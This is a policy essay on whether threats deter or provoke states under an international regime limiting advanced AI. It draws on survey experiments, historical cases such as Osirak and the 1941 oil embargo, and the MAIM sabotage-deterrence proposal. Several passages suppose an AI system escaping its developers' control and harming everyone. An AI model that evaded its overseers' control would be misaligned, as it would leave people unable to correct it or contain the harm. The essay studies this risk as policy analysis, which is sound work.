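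A feeling of national strength could have a similar effect. Pomeroy's evidence that it influences threat perception includes experiments in the United States and China and a survey of Russian elites. Leaders of rising states may therefore feel more fear than leaders of declining ones. If so, a country with a fast-growing AI industry might be more easily alarmed than its strength would suggest.

### From citizens to governments

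Almost all the people in these experiments were ordinary citizens, who will not decide whether to shut down a data centre. Other research suggests that policymakers are more patient than the public, think further ahead and are less inclined to gamble when facing a loss. But when Cebul and colleagues repeated their analysis on the respondents who most resembled policymakers, they got similar results.

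*Re-Assessing Elite-Public Gaps in Political Behavior* (Kertzer, 2022) compiled 162 pairs of results from experiments run on both political elites and the public, and found that political scientists tend to exaggerate how differently the two groups make decisions. The citizen samples are therefore more useful than they first appear. But this finding is an average across many experiments, and a particular cabinet may still react quite differently from the public.

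A few experiments have tested politicians. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon (2018), in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, asked members of the Israeli parliament to judge another country's resolve. Signals such as expensive military preparations or commitments that would be hard to retreat from made the country seem more resolved to both politicians and the public. How convincing politicians found them depended on their general views on foreign policy, not on their military or political experience. The study is good evidence that leaders notice such signals, but it tested whether they believe a threat, not whether they yield to it.

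Leaders usually decide in groups, but groups seem to do little to correct individual errors. *Hawkish Biases and Group Decision-Making* (Kertzer, Holmes and colleagues, 2022) reports three large experiments in which groups were just as likely as individuals to undervalue an offer because an adversary had made it, to see deliberate intent behind another's actions, and to take risks to avoid a loss. In *Diplomacy by Committee* (2025), Wayne and colleagues found that groups start with a higher estimate of an adversary's resolve than individuals do and revise it less when new information arrives. First impressions could therefore be hard to correct, both in the council of an AI regime and in the cabinet of the state it suspects.

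Public anger can matter even when leaders do not share it, because it makes backing down politically riskier at home. *Provocation, Public Opinion, and International Disputes* (Dafoe, Liu and colleagues, 2022) reports two survey experiments in China and a study of opinion around real American naval patrols in the South China Sea. Incidents that seemed provocative increased the pressure on the Chinese government to respond. Leaders who invoked a foreign provocation, even an exaggerated or long-past one, faced more disapproval if they then failed to act tough. A government that denounced a chip embargo as a national insult might therefore win support at first but find it harder to accept the regime's terms later.

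Leaders can, however, limit public disapproval when they back down. *Authoritarian Audiences, Rhetoric, and Propaganda in International Crises* describes two survey experiments in China in which citizens disapproved more of inaction if their government had explicitly threatened force, but approved of vague threats even when the government did not act on them. *Can China Back Down?* reports on a survey about a hypothetical conflict with Japan. The responses suggested that Chinese leaders could calm the public by threatening economic sanctions, appealing to China's peaceful identity or accepting United Nations mediation. A government may therefore be able to sound defiant in public while complying with an AI regime, and enforcers who took its speeches literally would misjudge it.

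### Applying the results to AI enforcement

The survey scenarios were about islands, sea access and military patrols, and the answers cannot be converted into the quantities an AI regime would need. For example, a 24-point rise in support for force cannot be used to estimate how many more chips a government would hide after a threat.

The size of the effects may not carry over to real crises either. Brutger, Kertzer and colleagues (2023) found in *Abstraction and Detail in Experimental Design* that adding context to a scenario weakens the effect of the detail being tested. Effects could therefore be smaller in a real crisis, which has far more context than a survey. They could also be larger, because a real death would receive much more attention than a paragraph about an imaginary one.

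The direction of the effects is more useful. A regime that carries out an attack should expect the target's resolve to rise, particularly if somebody dies, and proving the death accidental may not prevent this. The evidence is more favourable to threatening a penalty in advance, at least when the target believes both the threat and the promise that comes with it. Cutting off chips falls between the two because it causes a real loss but kills nobody. The experiments described here did not test a penalty of that kind.

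A closer test would give officials from several countries a scenario about a suspected data centre in their own country. Researchers could randomly vary whether the regime asks for the site to close, threatens to cut off chip supplies or has already cut them off, and whether inspectors have cleared the country's main rival. If the deterrence model fits, more officials should recommend closing the site after a threat than after a request. Under the spiral model, a threat should lead more of them to recommend hiding the chips elsewhere, especially if they do not know what the rival is doing.

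## What do historical cases show?

Governments have often faced coercion, and historians can sometimes learn later from archives what the leaders wanted. Five cases recur in arguments about the deterrence and spiral models. Israel's 1981 bombing of an Iraqi nuclear reactor is the closest of the five to AI enforcement because it targeted a technical programme.

### Fashoda, 1898

In July 1898, after two years crossing Africa, the French officer Jean-Baptiste Marchand and a small force reached Fashoda, an abandoned fort on the upper Nile in what is now South Sudan. The French government hoped that a post there would make Britain negotiate over Egypt, which British troops had occupied since 1882. In September, General Herbert Kitchener arrived with gunboats and a much larger force. Lord Salisbury, the British prime minister, refused to negotiate until Marchand left, and in October the Royal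 Navy prepared for war. The French cabinet ordered a withdrawal in early November, and the following March France gave up its claims in the Nile valley.

This was compellence, since Marchand was already there, and France had to back down publicly. But it had little to gain by staying. Its navy was weaker than Britain's, Marchand could not get reinforcements, and France's ally Russia offered no real help. The foreign minister, Théophile Delcassé, saw Germany as the main danger and wanted better relations with Britain. Leaving Fashoda hurt French pride without making France less safe. The resentment lasted for years, but in 1904 the two governments settled their colonial quarrels, with France accepting Britain's position in Egypt and Britain accepting France's in Morocco.

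Scholars disagree about why France yielded. The political scientist Christopher Layne credits British military superiority. Kenneth Schultz gives more weight to the British opposition, which made a bluff look unlikely by publicly backing Salisbury. If Schultz is right, an AI regime would gain from visible agreement among its members as well as from large penalties.

### The Anglo-German naval race

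In the same year, Germany began building a fleet meant as a threat. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz, who ran the German navy office, wanted a fleet that was weaker than the Royal Navy but strong enough to cripple it even in defeat, which would leave Britain exposed to other naval powers. He expected that Britain would then avoid a war with Germany and give way in colonial disputes. A second navy law in 1900 doubled the planned number of battleships from 19 to 38.

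Britain did the opposite of what Tirpitz expected. It settled its disputes with France and then, in 1907, with Russia, and it brought warships home from distant stations. In 1909, after a scare about the speed of German shipbuilding, the government ordered eight large battleships, although the Admiralty had asked for six and cabinet members who wanted to limit spending had offered four. Britain mainly wanted to keep what it had, and it responded to a threat by arming and finding allies, as the spiral model predicts.

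Germany's reaction to British firmness is harder to classify. By 1913, Tirpitz had accepted a fleet well short of Britain's, and Germany was putting more of its money into the army. British shipbuilding had worked as a deterrent at sea. But many Germans now believed that hostile powers had encircled them, and the army they were enlarging was more dangerous to France and Russia than the fleet had been to Britain. The last serious attempt at a bargain failed in 1912, when Germany wanted Britain to promise neutrality in a European war and Britain refused.

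British officials disagreed about what Germany wanted. In January 1907, Eyre Crowe of the Foreign Office wrote that Germany was either deliberately seeking dominance or drifting without a plan, and that Britain should be equally firm in both cases. Thomas Sanderson, who had recently retired as the office's senior official, replied that Germany was a touchy latecomer. He added that the British Empire must look to foreigners like a gouty giant who sprawled across the globe and screamed whenever anyone came near his fingers or toes.

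In 1961, the German historian Fritz Fischer used government records to argue that Germany's leaders had been willing to start a war to dominate Europe. His critics, led by Gerhard Ritter, replied that they had acted out of fear, above all of Russia's growing strength. Jervis wrote in 1988 that nobody could yet be sure whether Britain had judged Germany correctly. He suspected that Germany would have gone to war in 1914 even if it had known it would have to fight Britain, France and Russia together.

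He also doubted that the answer would have changed much for Britain, which could not accept a German victory in Europe whatever Germany's aims were. An AI regime would be in a similar position if it believed that a forbidden model would be catastrophic whoever built it. Knowing a state's motive would then help the regime decide how to influence that state, but not whether it could tolerate the project.

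### Germany in the 1930s

Hitler's Germany is the standard case for the deterrence model. In 1936, German troops entered the Rhineland, which the peace treaties had closed to them, and Britain and France did nothing to stop them. Germany annexed Austria in March 1938. At Munich that September, Britain and France agreed to let Germany take the Sudetenland, the largely German-speaking border region of Czechoslovakia. Germany occupied Prague six months later. Britain and France then promised to defend Poland, but Hitler told his generals in August that his enemies were little worms and that he had seen them at Munich. Germany invaded Poland on 1 September 1939.

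The concessions appear to have had the effect the deterrence model predicts, but firmness might not have kept the peace either. Notes of a meeting in November 1937 record Hitler telling his commanders that Germany would have to take living space by force, by 1943–45 at the latest. Jervis concluded that the appeasers misread Hitler completely, while their opponents failed to see that nothing short of war would stop him. Britain and France would have fought earlier, when the military balance favoured them, if they had understood him. But if Hitler had understood how determined they were, he might have found a way to fight on better terms, so a more believable threat could have made Germany more dangerous without making it more peaceful.

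The main dissenter was the British historian A. J. P. Taylor, who argued in 1961 that Hitler was an opportunist whom Western leaders misled by giving way. Jervis noted that almost every other view of Hitler implies that no one could have deterred him. Defenders of Neville Chamberlain, the British prime minister who signed the Munich agreement, say he gained a year in which Britain built fighters and radar stations. His critics answer that Germany used the same year to rearm and took over Czechoslovakia's weapons and arms factories.

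If Jervis is right, Germany is an example of the situation Van Evera describes, in which neither threats nor offers work. An AI regime would need to recognise such a state early, because each round of negotiation might leave that state better prepared.

### The 1941 oil embargo on Japan

Japan had been fighting to control China since 1937. When its troops moved into southern Indochina in July 1941, the United States froze Japanese funds, and by August it was selling Japan no oil. About 80 per cent of Japan's oil came from the United States, and its reserves would last roughly two years. In October, the navy's chief of staff, Nagano Osami, told other leaders that the fleet was burning 400 tons of oil an hour. On 7 December, Japan attacked the American fleet at Pearl Harbor, while its armies set out to capture the oilfields of the Dutch East Indies.

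Japan was expansionist and insecure. It wanted to dominate China, though it did not need to do so to defend its territory. Its leaders also feared that the embargo would paralyse their forces and that new American warships would soon leave Japan hopelessly behind. In Jervis's account, Japan's leaders overestimated their chances because they thought the United States might fight a limited war and accept defeat. They could have chosen war even without that mistake, because they equated giving up China with giving up national survival.

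The embargo increased both the penalty for expansion and the fear behind it. Glaser thought a state that expands out of fear may need reassurance as well as a penalty, but the Americans offered little. In November, Japan proposed to leave southern Indochina if it could buy oil again. American officials drafted a temporary compromise, then dropped it and asked Japan to withdraw from all of Indochina and China.

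Historians dispute how deliberate the 1941 US oil embargo on Japan was. Some believe that President Roosevelt meant to allow limited oil sales, and that officials led by Dean Acheson, then an assistant secretary of state, turned the freeze into a complete ban by refusing to release frozen Japanese funds. Others think Roosevelt wanted a full embargo, partly to discourage Japan from attacking the Soviet Union, which Germany had just invaded. On the first account, subordinates made the threat more severe than Roosevelt intended. The same could happen in an AI regime if customs officers or chip companies refused sales that the governing council meant to allow.

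It is also unclear whether the two countries could have compromised. Jervis thought they could not, because their aims in China were incompatible and their growing hostility mostly revealed that conflict. If he was right, 1941 was not a true spiral, although the embargo may still have determined when Japan attacked.

Advanced chips resemble oil in some ways but not in others:

| | Oil for Japan in 1941 | Advanced AI chips |
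|---|---|---|
| Control of supply | The United States sold Japan most of its oil | A few companies in a few countries make most of the chips and the machines for making them |
| After a cut-off | Reserves shrink every day | Installed chips keep working for years but fall behind newer ones |
| What the state loses | The use of its ships, aircraft and much of its industry | The ability to expand its computing capacity and replace old chips |
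| Taking a replacement by force | Possible, because captured oilfields can produce again | Difficult, because chip factories depend on foreign machines, parts and engineers |
| Secret stocks | Bulky | Easier to hide in small clusters |

A chip embargo would thus lack what made the oil embargo on Japan so dangerous, a reserve that was running down towards a known date. It would also give the target less reason to invade its supplier. The target would be more likely to smuggle and hoard chips and rush to build its own factories. The comparison becomes closer if the regime can switch off chips that a state already has, as some of the monitoring tools in the draft treaty would allow. That state would then lack even the temporary reserve that Japan had.

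### Osirak: attacking a technical programme

In the mid-1970s, Iraq asked France for a type of reactor that could have produced enough plutonium for five to eight nuclear warheads a year. France instead sold it a research reactor, usually called Osirak, that was much less suitable for producing plutonium. Saddam Hussein, then vice-president, said publicly in 1975 that the purchase was the first real step towards an Arab atomic weapon. Israel first tried to stop the project by sabotage. In April 1979, its agents blew up equipment for the reactor at a plant in France, and they may also have murdered engineers who worked for Iraq.

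On 7 June 1981, eight Israeli F-16 aircraft destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it had begun operating. The attack took less than two minutes and killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French civilian, according to the University of Southern California's Dornsife College. Israel's prime minister, Menachem Begin, then declared that his country would not let any enemy develop weapons of mass destruction, so the strike also served as a threat of further attacks.

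Many American officials later treated the raid as a model. Ehud Barak, a former Israeli prime minister, estimated in 2002 that it had delayed Iraq by up to 15 years. The American political scientist Dan Reiter disputed this in his 2005 paper *Preventive Attacks Against Nuclear Programs and the "Success" at Osiraq*. He first collected estimates of how much plutonium the reactor could have made. The table gives these estimates and the time each implies for making 5 kilograms, the minimum for even a very sophisticated bomb.

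| Who made the estimate | Plutonium per year | Time to make 5 kg |
|---|---|---|
| Israel | 8 kg | 7.5 months |
| France | 4 kg | 15 months |
| Iraq | 2 kg | 2.5 years |
| US Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) | 1 kg | 5 years |

The CIA thought that surrounding the reactor's core with a blanket of uranium might raise plutonium output to 10 kilograms a year, but that Iraq could hardly do this unnoticed. All the estimates assume that Iraq evaded inspection. Reiter considered this unlikely because French technicians worked at the site permanently. Making enough plutonium for one bomb would have taken some 1,200 movements of radioactive rods and so much extra fuel that France, the only supplier, would have noticed and stopped deliveries.

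Sceptics pointed out that Iraq had already kept international inspectors away for several months in 1980, after an Iranian air raid. Reiter replied that some French technicians had stayed and that the inspectors later accounted for all the fuel. His argument is persuasive, but it is partly a forecast. The reactor never ran, so Iraq and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had not yet settled the detailed inspection rules, including those for cameras.

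The political scientist Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer went further in *Revisiting Osirak* (2011), using Iraqi sources that had since become available. She concluded that the attack triggered a secret weapons programme that had not existed before. *Inevitability and Overconfidence in the Launching of War*, in The National Interest, summarises her finding that Iraq's nuclear effort was drifting before the strike and that political support for a weapons option was "inconsistent at best". In *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a Belfer Center policy brief, she explained that Iraq wanted the reactor to gain experience in case it later acquired a better one that nobody inspected.

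In Braut-Hegghammer's account, the strike started Iraq's weapons programme. Reiter, however, reported that Saddam had already ordered his scientists in December 1979 to build a weapon, which would mean the strike accelerated an existing programme. Reiter's source was the memoir of Khidhir Hamza, an Iraqi nuclear scientist who defected and whose honesty others have questioned.

In September 1981, three months after Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor, Saddam Hussein brought back Jafar Dhia Jafar, Iraq's leading nuclear physicist, whom he had imprisoned two years earlier. According to Jafar's memoir, Saddam told him that Iraq could not hold off Israeli aggression without a deterrent and would now build one in secret. Jafar persuaded him to stay in the Non-Proliferation Treaty, which banned Iraq from having nuclear weapons, because leaving would reveal his intentions. Inspectors could keep confirming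 that Osirak was in ruins while Iraq worked on a weapon elsewhere. The Soviet intelligence service taught the Iraqis to disperse their buildings, hide the heat the buildings gave off, and fit walls that would blow out in an explosion but leave the structure standing.

#### How much did the programme grow?

Writers on the strike often repeat that Iraq's programme grew from 400 scientists and $400 million to 7,000 scientists and $10 billion. Reiter gives these figures, citing Jafar's memoir and a television interview with Hamza. In that interview, on CNN's *National Terrorism Alert Goes Up; Interview With Saddam's Bomb Maker* (2003), Hamza said that 400 "scientists and technologists" ran the programme before the attack and that "we became 7,000" afterwards. The $400 million was what Iraq had invested by the time of the attack, including the French reactor and related Italian plants, and the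 $10 billion was what it invested in the later secret programme. Neither sum is an annual budget, and Hamza did not say when the staff reached 7,000.

Hamza's numbers also vary. History News Network reports his estimate that 12,000 scientists and technicians were working on a weapon within six years of the strike. Saddam's son-in-law Hussein Kamil, who ran the weapons programme before he defected, called Hamza a professional liar, and the former weapons inspector David Albright, who had once co-written an article with him, came to think that he exaggerated. The seventeenfold rise in staff is therefore not a reliable measurement, but the increase itself is well supported. Another Iraqi scientist, Imad Khadduri, recalled going ahead at full speed with unlimited resources.

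More people and money did not bring Iraq's nuclear programme quick results. *Why Saddam and Gaddafi Failed to get the Bomb* (Braut-Hegghammer, 2016) describes scientists who spent their days blaming one another in meetings. In 1985, they promised Saddam a major breakthrough by 1990 without specifying what it would be. Two years later, they knew they would miss the deadline, but nobody wanted to tell him. The programme began to make progress only in the late 1980s, after Kamil took charge and started buying equipment abroad. By August 1990, Iraq had one working centrifuge for enriching uranium and plans for a thousand.

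#### Did the strike buy time?

Defenders of the strike emphasise that Iraq still had no bomb when it fought the United States and its allies in 1991. Inspectors then dismantled its programme. Jeremy Tamsett made the fullest case in 2004. He argued that Israel's destruction of the reactor forced Iraq to switch from plutonium to enriched uranium, which raised supply and engineering problems that Iraq never overcame. He also argued that the raid made foreign suppliers more careful and used up resources that Iraq might have spent on a secret reactor.

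Reiter answered that Tamsett had assumed an output of 25 kilograms of plutonium a year, far above the other estimates. Iraq planned a secret reactor, but probably only because it had lost Osirak, and the project never got beyond theoretical studies. Iraq also bought important equipment abroad throughout the 1980s, including German centrifuge technology. In 1991 its scientists had still not solved several bomb-design problems, which they would have faced whether they used plutonium or uranium.

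Braut-Hegghammer found that the strike pushed Iraq onto a harder and slower technical route, which partly supports the case for delay. The strike delayed Iraq by years if the alternative was a determined effort to make plutonium, but it left Iraq closer to a bomb in 1990 if the alternative was the drifting programme she describes. She thinks Iraq would probably have had nuclear weapons by the mid-1990s if Saddam had not invaded Kuwait and started a war that ended the programme. If the strike did delay Iraq overall, its benefit therefore came largely from Saddam's blunder in invading Kuwait, which Israel could not have foreseen in 1981.

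The strike also made Iraq harder to monitor. The CIA's *The Iraqi Nuclear Program* (1983) called the raid a significant setback that had probably not changed Iraq's long-range ambitions. It noted that Iraq was paying more attention to secrecy, but CIA analysts still saw "no identifiable nuclear weapon program". The State Department's intelligence branch was more worried. In a declassified assessment described in The Independent's *Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq nuclear reactor* (2021), the branch warned that the attack might have done more harm than good and correctly predicted that Iraq would spend years evading inspectors.

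#### What did Saddam want?

Saddam wanted the bomb to support a war against Israel as well as to protect Iraq from Israel and Iran. In 2003, American forces captured recordings and transcripts of his meetings, and the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Why Did Saddam Want the Bomb?* (2011) quotes several from before the strike. In 1978, he told officers that Israel would threaten to use its nuclear weapons if Arab armies advanced, but that if Iraq had the bomb too, the threats would cancel out and the armies could keep fighting. In March 1979, he described a war of many months to take back the land that Israel had captured in 1967.

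Brands and Palkki (2011), in *Saddam, Israel, and the Bomb*, conclude that Saddam Hussein's interest in the weapon centred on these offensive aims. This is compatible with Braut-Hegghammer's finding, because a leader can want a weapon for years without organising a serious effort to build it. Saddam was already expansionist and insecure before the 1981 strike, which did not reduce his ambitions and gave him a more urgent reason to want a deterrent.

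Bombing a data centre could have a similar result, but the physical effects would differ. Osirak was a single building that Iraq could not replace without a foreign supplier, and France declined to rebuild it. An AI regime that controlled chip supplies could likewise refuse to replace what it had destroyed. But a government can store a partly trained model and its code at a second site, which it cannot do with a reactor, and resume work on any chips it has left. Braut-Hegghammer suggests in the Belfer Center brief that attacks are most likely to discourage states in the earliest stages of a nuclear programme, which may find rebuilding too expensive. States that have mastered the technology can recover faster and may become more determined. If AI follows that pattern, force would be least effective against the countries with the most capable developers.

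### Why such cases are hard to read

Each of these cases became famous because something had already gone wrong. Even at Fashoda, Britain's earlier warnings had failed to keep France away from the Nile. When a threat works in advance, there is no crisis for historians to study. Jervis also observed that historians are drawn to conflict more than to peaceful relations.

The distortion can be large. Suppose 100 states face the same standing threat. Sixty never wanted to cheat, 20 wanted to but are deterred, and 20 cheat anyway, which leads to crises in which five of them back down. Someone who studies only the crises sees the threat succeed in five cases out of 20, or 25 per cent. Someone who also counts every quiet state as a success gets 85 per cent. The true success rate among the states that were tempted is 25 out of 40, or about 63 per cent, but nobody can calculate it without knowing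 which of the quiet states wanted to cheat. These figures also leave out any of the 60 honest states that the threat frightened into arming later.

Hindsight is also a problem. Scholars usually classify a state's motives after they know the outcome, so they call a state expansionist if it kept attacking its neighbours and a security seeker if it later made peace. The finding that firmness works against expansionist states may therefore be partly circular. France looks like a state with limited aims because it left Fashoda and settled with Britain a few years later. If it had fought, historians might describe the same Nile expedition as the start of an attempt to take Egypt.

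*Misperception and the Causes of War* (Levy 1983) discusses how hard it is to identify a misperception and show that it helped cause a war. Jervis pointed out that officials' judgements are usually probabilistic. An official who thinks a state is probably aggressive may have judged the evidence well even if the state turns out to be peaceful, and an official who turns out to be right may have judged it badly. Soon after Hitler took power, Robert Vansittart, the senior official at the British Foreign Office, predicted that Germany would rearm as fast as it could to overturn the existing order. He was right, but when military officials disagreed, he said only that he had more insight and knew the Germans better. Jervis could not tell whether Vansittart had reasoned better than they had.

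Records of what leaders said in private before the threat arrived are the best protection against hindsight. The records of Saddam's meetings in 1978 and 1979 and the notes of Hitler's 1937 conference are therefore strong evidence of the two leaders' aims, though historians dispute how literally to take the Hitler notes. Jafar's account of what Saddam told him after the strike is weaker evidence because he published it more than twenty years later. An AI regime would seldom have either kind of record when it had to decide.

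## Does advanced AI make spirals more likely?

An AI regime that cannot read a government's private records can still study the technology it is trying to limit. Of Jervis's four worlds, threats are most dangerous in the one where attack has the advantage and preparations for attack and defence look alike. For AI, it also matters that a lead might compound, because AI can help build better AI, and that a system that escaped its developers' control would harm the country that built it along with everyone else.

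### Can outsiders tell a forbidden run from a permitted one?

The chips in a data centre reveal little about its purpose, and the model itself gives only limited clues. *Refining MAIM* (2025), an essay from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which also wrote the draft treaty, points out that abilities tend to advance together. A model trained to write software will probably also be better at AI research. Later work can also add abilities that nobody tested for, and a foreign government has to judge all this from a distance.

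Katzke and Futerman (2024), in *The Manhattan Trap*, are more hopeful because they separate superintelligence from AI in general. They use a scheme from Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, which classifies technologies with both civilian and military uses by how easily outsiders can tell the uses apart and how deeply the technology is embedded in the economy and the armed forces. Arms control works best when the uses are easy to tell apart and the technology is not deeply embedded, since inspectors then need to see little and learn few other secrets. AI in general meets neither condition, but a superintelligence project might meet both, because it would need the very largest data centres and no economy would yet depend on it. Katzke and Futerman accept that this would change if developers could spread a training run across many sites or manage with far less computation.

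The draft treaty's limit on computation avoids part of this problem, but a regime may still have to act on indirect signs. In the AI Frontiers commentary *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), Jason Ross Arnold imagines American analysts who see China stockpiling advanced chips and conclude that it is surging ahead, when it is really preparing a national cloud computing service.

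False alarms could outnumber correct ones. Suppose two of 100 large sites are carrying out forbidden runs, and intelligence services flag 90 per cent of forbidden runs and 5 per cent of innocent sites. On average, they will flag 1.8 forbidden runs and 4.9 innocent sites, so nearly three-quarters of their alarms will be false. A compliant state that is threatened because of a false alarm learns that obeying the limits does not protect it.

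### How much would the winner gain?

In AI strategy, a "decisive strategic advantage" is a lead large enough for its holder to dominate every rival. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) argues that superintelligence could provide one. A state with sole access to superhuman AI scientists could develop new weapons faster than others could counter them, and might even be able to disarm a nuclear power. A government that believes this faces Jervis's doubly dangerous world, even if the belief is false. Coming second could be fatal, and a frightened state would build the same system as an ambitious one.

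The belief that a lead in AI brings dominance may well be wrong. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the most competent humans in every cognitive field. It describes AI progress as a series of levels. A state at level 30 might dominate one at level 15, but not necessarily one at level 29. A state that is behind can also stay close by stealing the leader's model or by training its own model on the leader's outputs. Oscar Delaney adds in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that even an early superintelligence would probably leave some nuclear weapons usable, and a few dozen surviving warheads would be enough for a terrible retaliation.

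Analysts still disagree about whether AI could locate hidden submarines and missile launchers. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) reports that some fear it could, while others, such as the political scientist James Fearon, expect countermeasures to prevent this. The paper warns that even an unfounded fear of a first strike could make states quick to shoot in a crisis.

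Today's military AI looks less alarming. *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* notes that cheap drones and constant surveillance in Ukraine have inflicted ruinous losses on massed armoured attacks, which favours the defender. It also reports analyst Paul Scharre's view that the present competition is an ordinary security dilemma. AI is a general technology that nobody can count like missiles, and military spending on it is growing far more slowly than in a real arms race.

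Present military AI therefore seems closer to Jervis's world in which defence has the advantage but offensive and defensive preparations look alike, so states can wait for better evidence. They would stop waiting if their leaders came to believe that an AI system could give one side a decisive advantage, even if no one had built it yet.

### Does a small lead grow?

Unlike a lead in battleships, a lead in AI might help a country pull further ahead, since better AI can speed up AI research. *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that a small American lead could compound into a much larger one, and that adversaries might be tempted to start a preventive conflict before that happened.

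A small lead in AI can grow quickly if better AI speeds up further progress. Suppose one state's AI starts at an ability level of 1.2 and another's at 1. If both improve at the same percentage rate, the first stays 20 per cent ahead. But if each state's growth rate is proportional to the ability of its own AI, and is 100 per cent a year at level 1, the two states reach 3 and 2 after six months, and 30 and 5 after less than ten months.

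In Richardson's equations, a country's existing arms slow its further buildup. Self-improving AI would reverse this effect because each advance would speed up the next, and the race would then have no stable equilibrium even if neither country reacted to the other. How far this will happen is uncertain. Diminishing returns and the time needed to build chips and power stations could slow the leader.

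Compounding also affects how long a threatener has to respond. Delaney points out that a very fast acceleration could take rivals by surprise, while a very slow one might never produce a decisive lead. Deterrence by threat of sabotage needs an acceleration between these extremes, lasting months or years. Hendrycks and Khoja say most projections fall in that range. But the acceleration may have no obvious starting point. Rendall and colleagues wrote in October 2026 that its early stages were arguably already visible, because AI coding agents had become so important to AI engineering.

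### Would losing control hurt the violator too?

A state that trains a forbidden AI model may lose control of it and suffer along with everyone else, whereas a state that cheats on a missile treaty can probably control the missiles it gains. A government that takes this danger seriously expects to gain less from a violation, so a weaker threat can deter it.

*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) assumes that racing carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe, based loosely on expert surveys. In the original compliance example, a government valued a forbidden run at 100 and expected a penalty of 60, so it went ahead. If it instead saw an 85 per cent chance of gaining 100 and a 15 per cent chance of losing 500, the run would be worth only 85 − 75 = 10 to it, and the same penalty would be more than enough to deter it.

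The calculation depends on what the government believes. Scher and colleagues want the regime to be able to use force as a last resort because some states may wrongly see a recklessly built superintelligence as a benefit. Rendall and colleagues think policymakers may dismiss the subject as science fiction. That would make them less likely to start a preventive war, but also less afraid of their own project.

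Fear of losing control also does little to restrain a government that expects its rival to take the risk anyway. Katzke and Futerman give the example of an American government that sees a 10 per cent chance of losing control of its own superintelligence and a 20 per cent chance that China will build one if America does not. It considers the two outcomes equally disastrous. If it cares only about survival, it will go ahead, because a 10 per cent risk is better than a 20 per cent one. If inspections cut its estimate for China to 5 per cent, it would hold back without any threat.

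### MAIM: deterrence by sabotage

The fullest argument that threats can restrain an AI race is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, proposed it in March 2025 with Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI.

Hendrycks and Khoja argue that fear gives states a reason to stop a rival from building superintelligence, and that states also have the means. A rival could use it to dominate everyone else, or lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Leading AI developers need data centres too large and hot to bury easily, their security is lax, and a powerful state could block their hardware supplies for months or years.

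A state that understands this threat should expect its bid for dominance to fail, so it should not make one. The threatened attacks escalate from covert interference in training runs to open cyberattacks, then to missile strikes on data centres, and eventually to wider hostilities. Starting with the mildest attacks gives the target a chance to stop before the damage becomes severe.

*Superintelligence Strategy*, the paper that proposed MAIM, compares it with mutual assured destruction, under which nuclear powers deter each other by threatening to retaliate. But under MAIM a state attacks to stop a rival from finishing its AI project, so the victim need not have attacked anyone. Hendrycks and Khoja draw an analogy with American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

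Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum observe that MAIM may rest on a form of defensive realism, the theory that states put their own survival first. MAIM would then be an unusual mixture of the two models, because it directs the threats of the deterrence model at the states of the spiral model, which act largely out of fear. Whether a threat of sabotage calms such a state depends on whether it believes it will be safe if it stops its AI project.

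Iskander Rehman and colleagues at the RAND Corporation called threats to sabotage AI development "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja replied that this confuses self-defence with aggression, because the state seeking total dominance is the coercive one. Their reply holds if the target is seeking dominance, but if it is racing because it fears being dominated, both governments can describe their actions as self-defence, and the security dilemma remains.

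The proposal does include measures against a spiral. Rivals would allow inspections, avoid fortifying AI projects in ways that would alarm others, and discuss which activities would provoke sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja expect mutual threats to lead towards agreement, because a state that fears sabotage has a reason to show its rivals that it is not racing.

### Does MAIM meet the conditions for deterrence?

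MIRI's essay agrees that states will act if a rival is building superintelligence, but it doubts that MAIM would be a reliable deterrent. It lists seven conditions for successful deterrence. The table shows its doubts alongside Hendrycks and Khoja's replies to MAIM's critics.

| Condition | MIRI's assessment | Answer from Hendrycks and Khoja |
|---|---|---|
| A state must cross the red line to reach the forbidden goal | A state can creep towards it through many small advances | Fully automated AI research is a distinct activity that others can single out |
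| Others can monitor the red line | Progress is hard to judge from abroad and may be too fast | It would probably take months or years, and transparency would allow earlier red lines |
| The threatener can state it clearly | MAIM does not define it precisely | Ambiguity can deter too, and early sabotage makes the line clear |
| The threatener has the means | Sabotage would probably delay a project without ending it | Data centres, security and supply chains are all vulnerable |
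| The threatener has the will | Open attacks risk escalation, though a ladder of small steps may help | Attitudes will change as governments grasp the danger |
| The threat outweighs the gain | A delay is a weak penalty beside the prospect of world dominance | Sabotage still slows a rival and steers it away from the riskiest methods |
| The target responds to costs | Caution would help, but fear or ambition may lead to gambles | A state that expected a firm response would not race at all costs |

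The fourth and sixth conditions are connected. Rehman and colleagues pointed out that a state that halts its programme loses much the same thing as a state whose programme is sabotaged. Suppose a superintelligence project would be worth 100 and sabotage would stop it four times out of five. Racing is still worth 20 on average, before the cost of the project, while stopping is worth nothing. The threat deters only if the project costs more than 20 or the attackers add further punishment. MIRI fears that they would have to attack things unrelated to AI to deter the state, and that this would make escalation much more likely.

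There is little experience to test this on. The MIRI essay mentions tabletop exercises in which the teams playing the United States and China regularly sabotaged each other's AI projects. Progress slowed but never stopped. In a real case, the Stuxnet computer worm, which attacked Iran's nuclear programme, probably damaged only about 11 per cent of the centrifuges it could have reached.

Under the MAIM proposal, states would use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, but they would also need something like inspections to know when to carry out the threat. MIRI proposes moving the red line much earlier, to the making of advanced chips or their concentration in data centres. Other states can see those activities and can interrupt them before the gain from advanced AI is close enough to be tempting. The drawback is that the world would also have to wait for some of AI's benefits.

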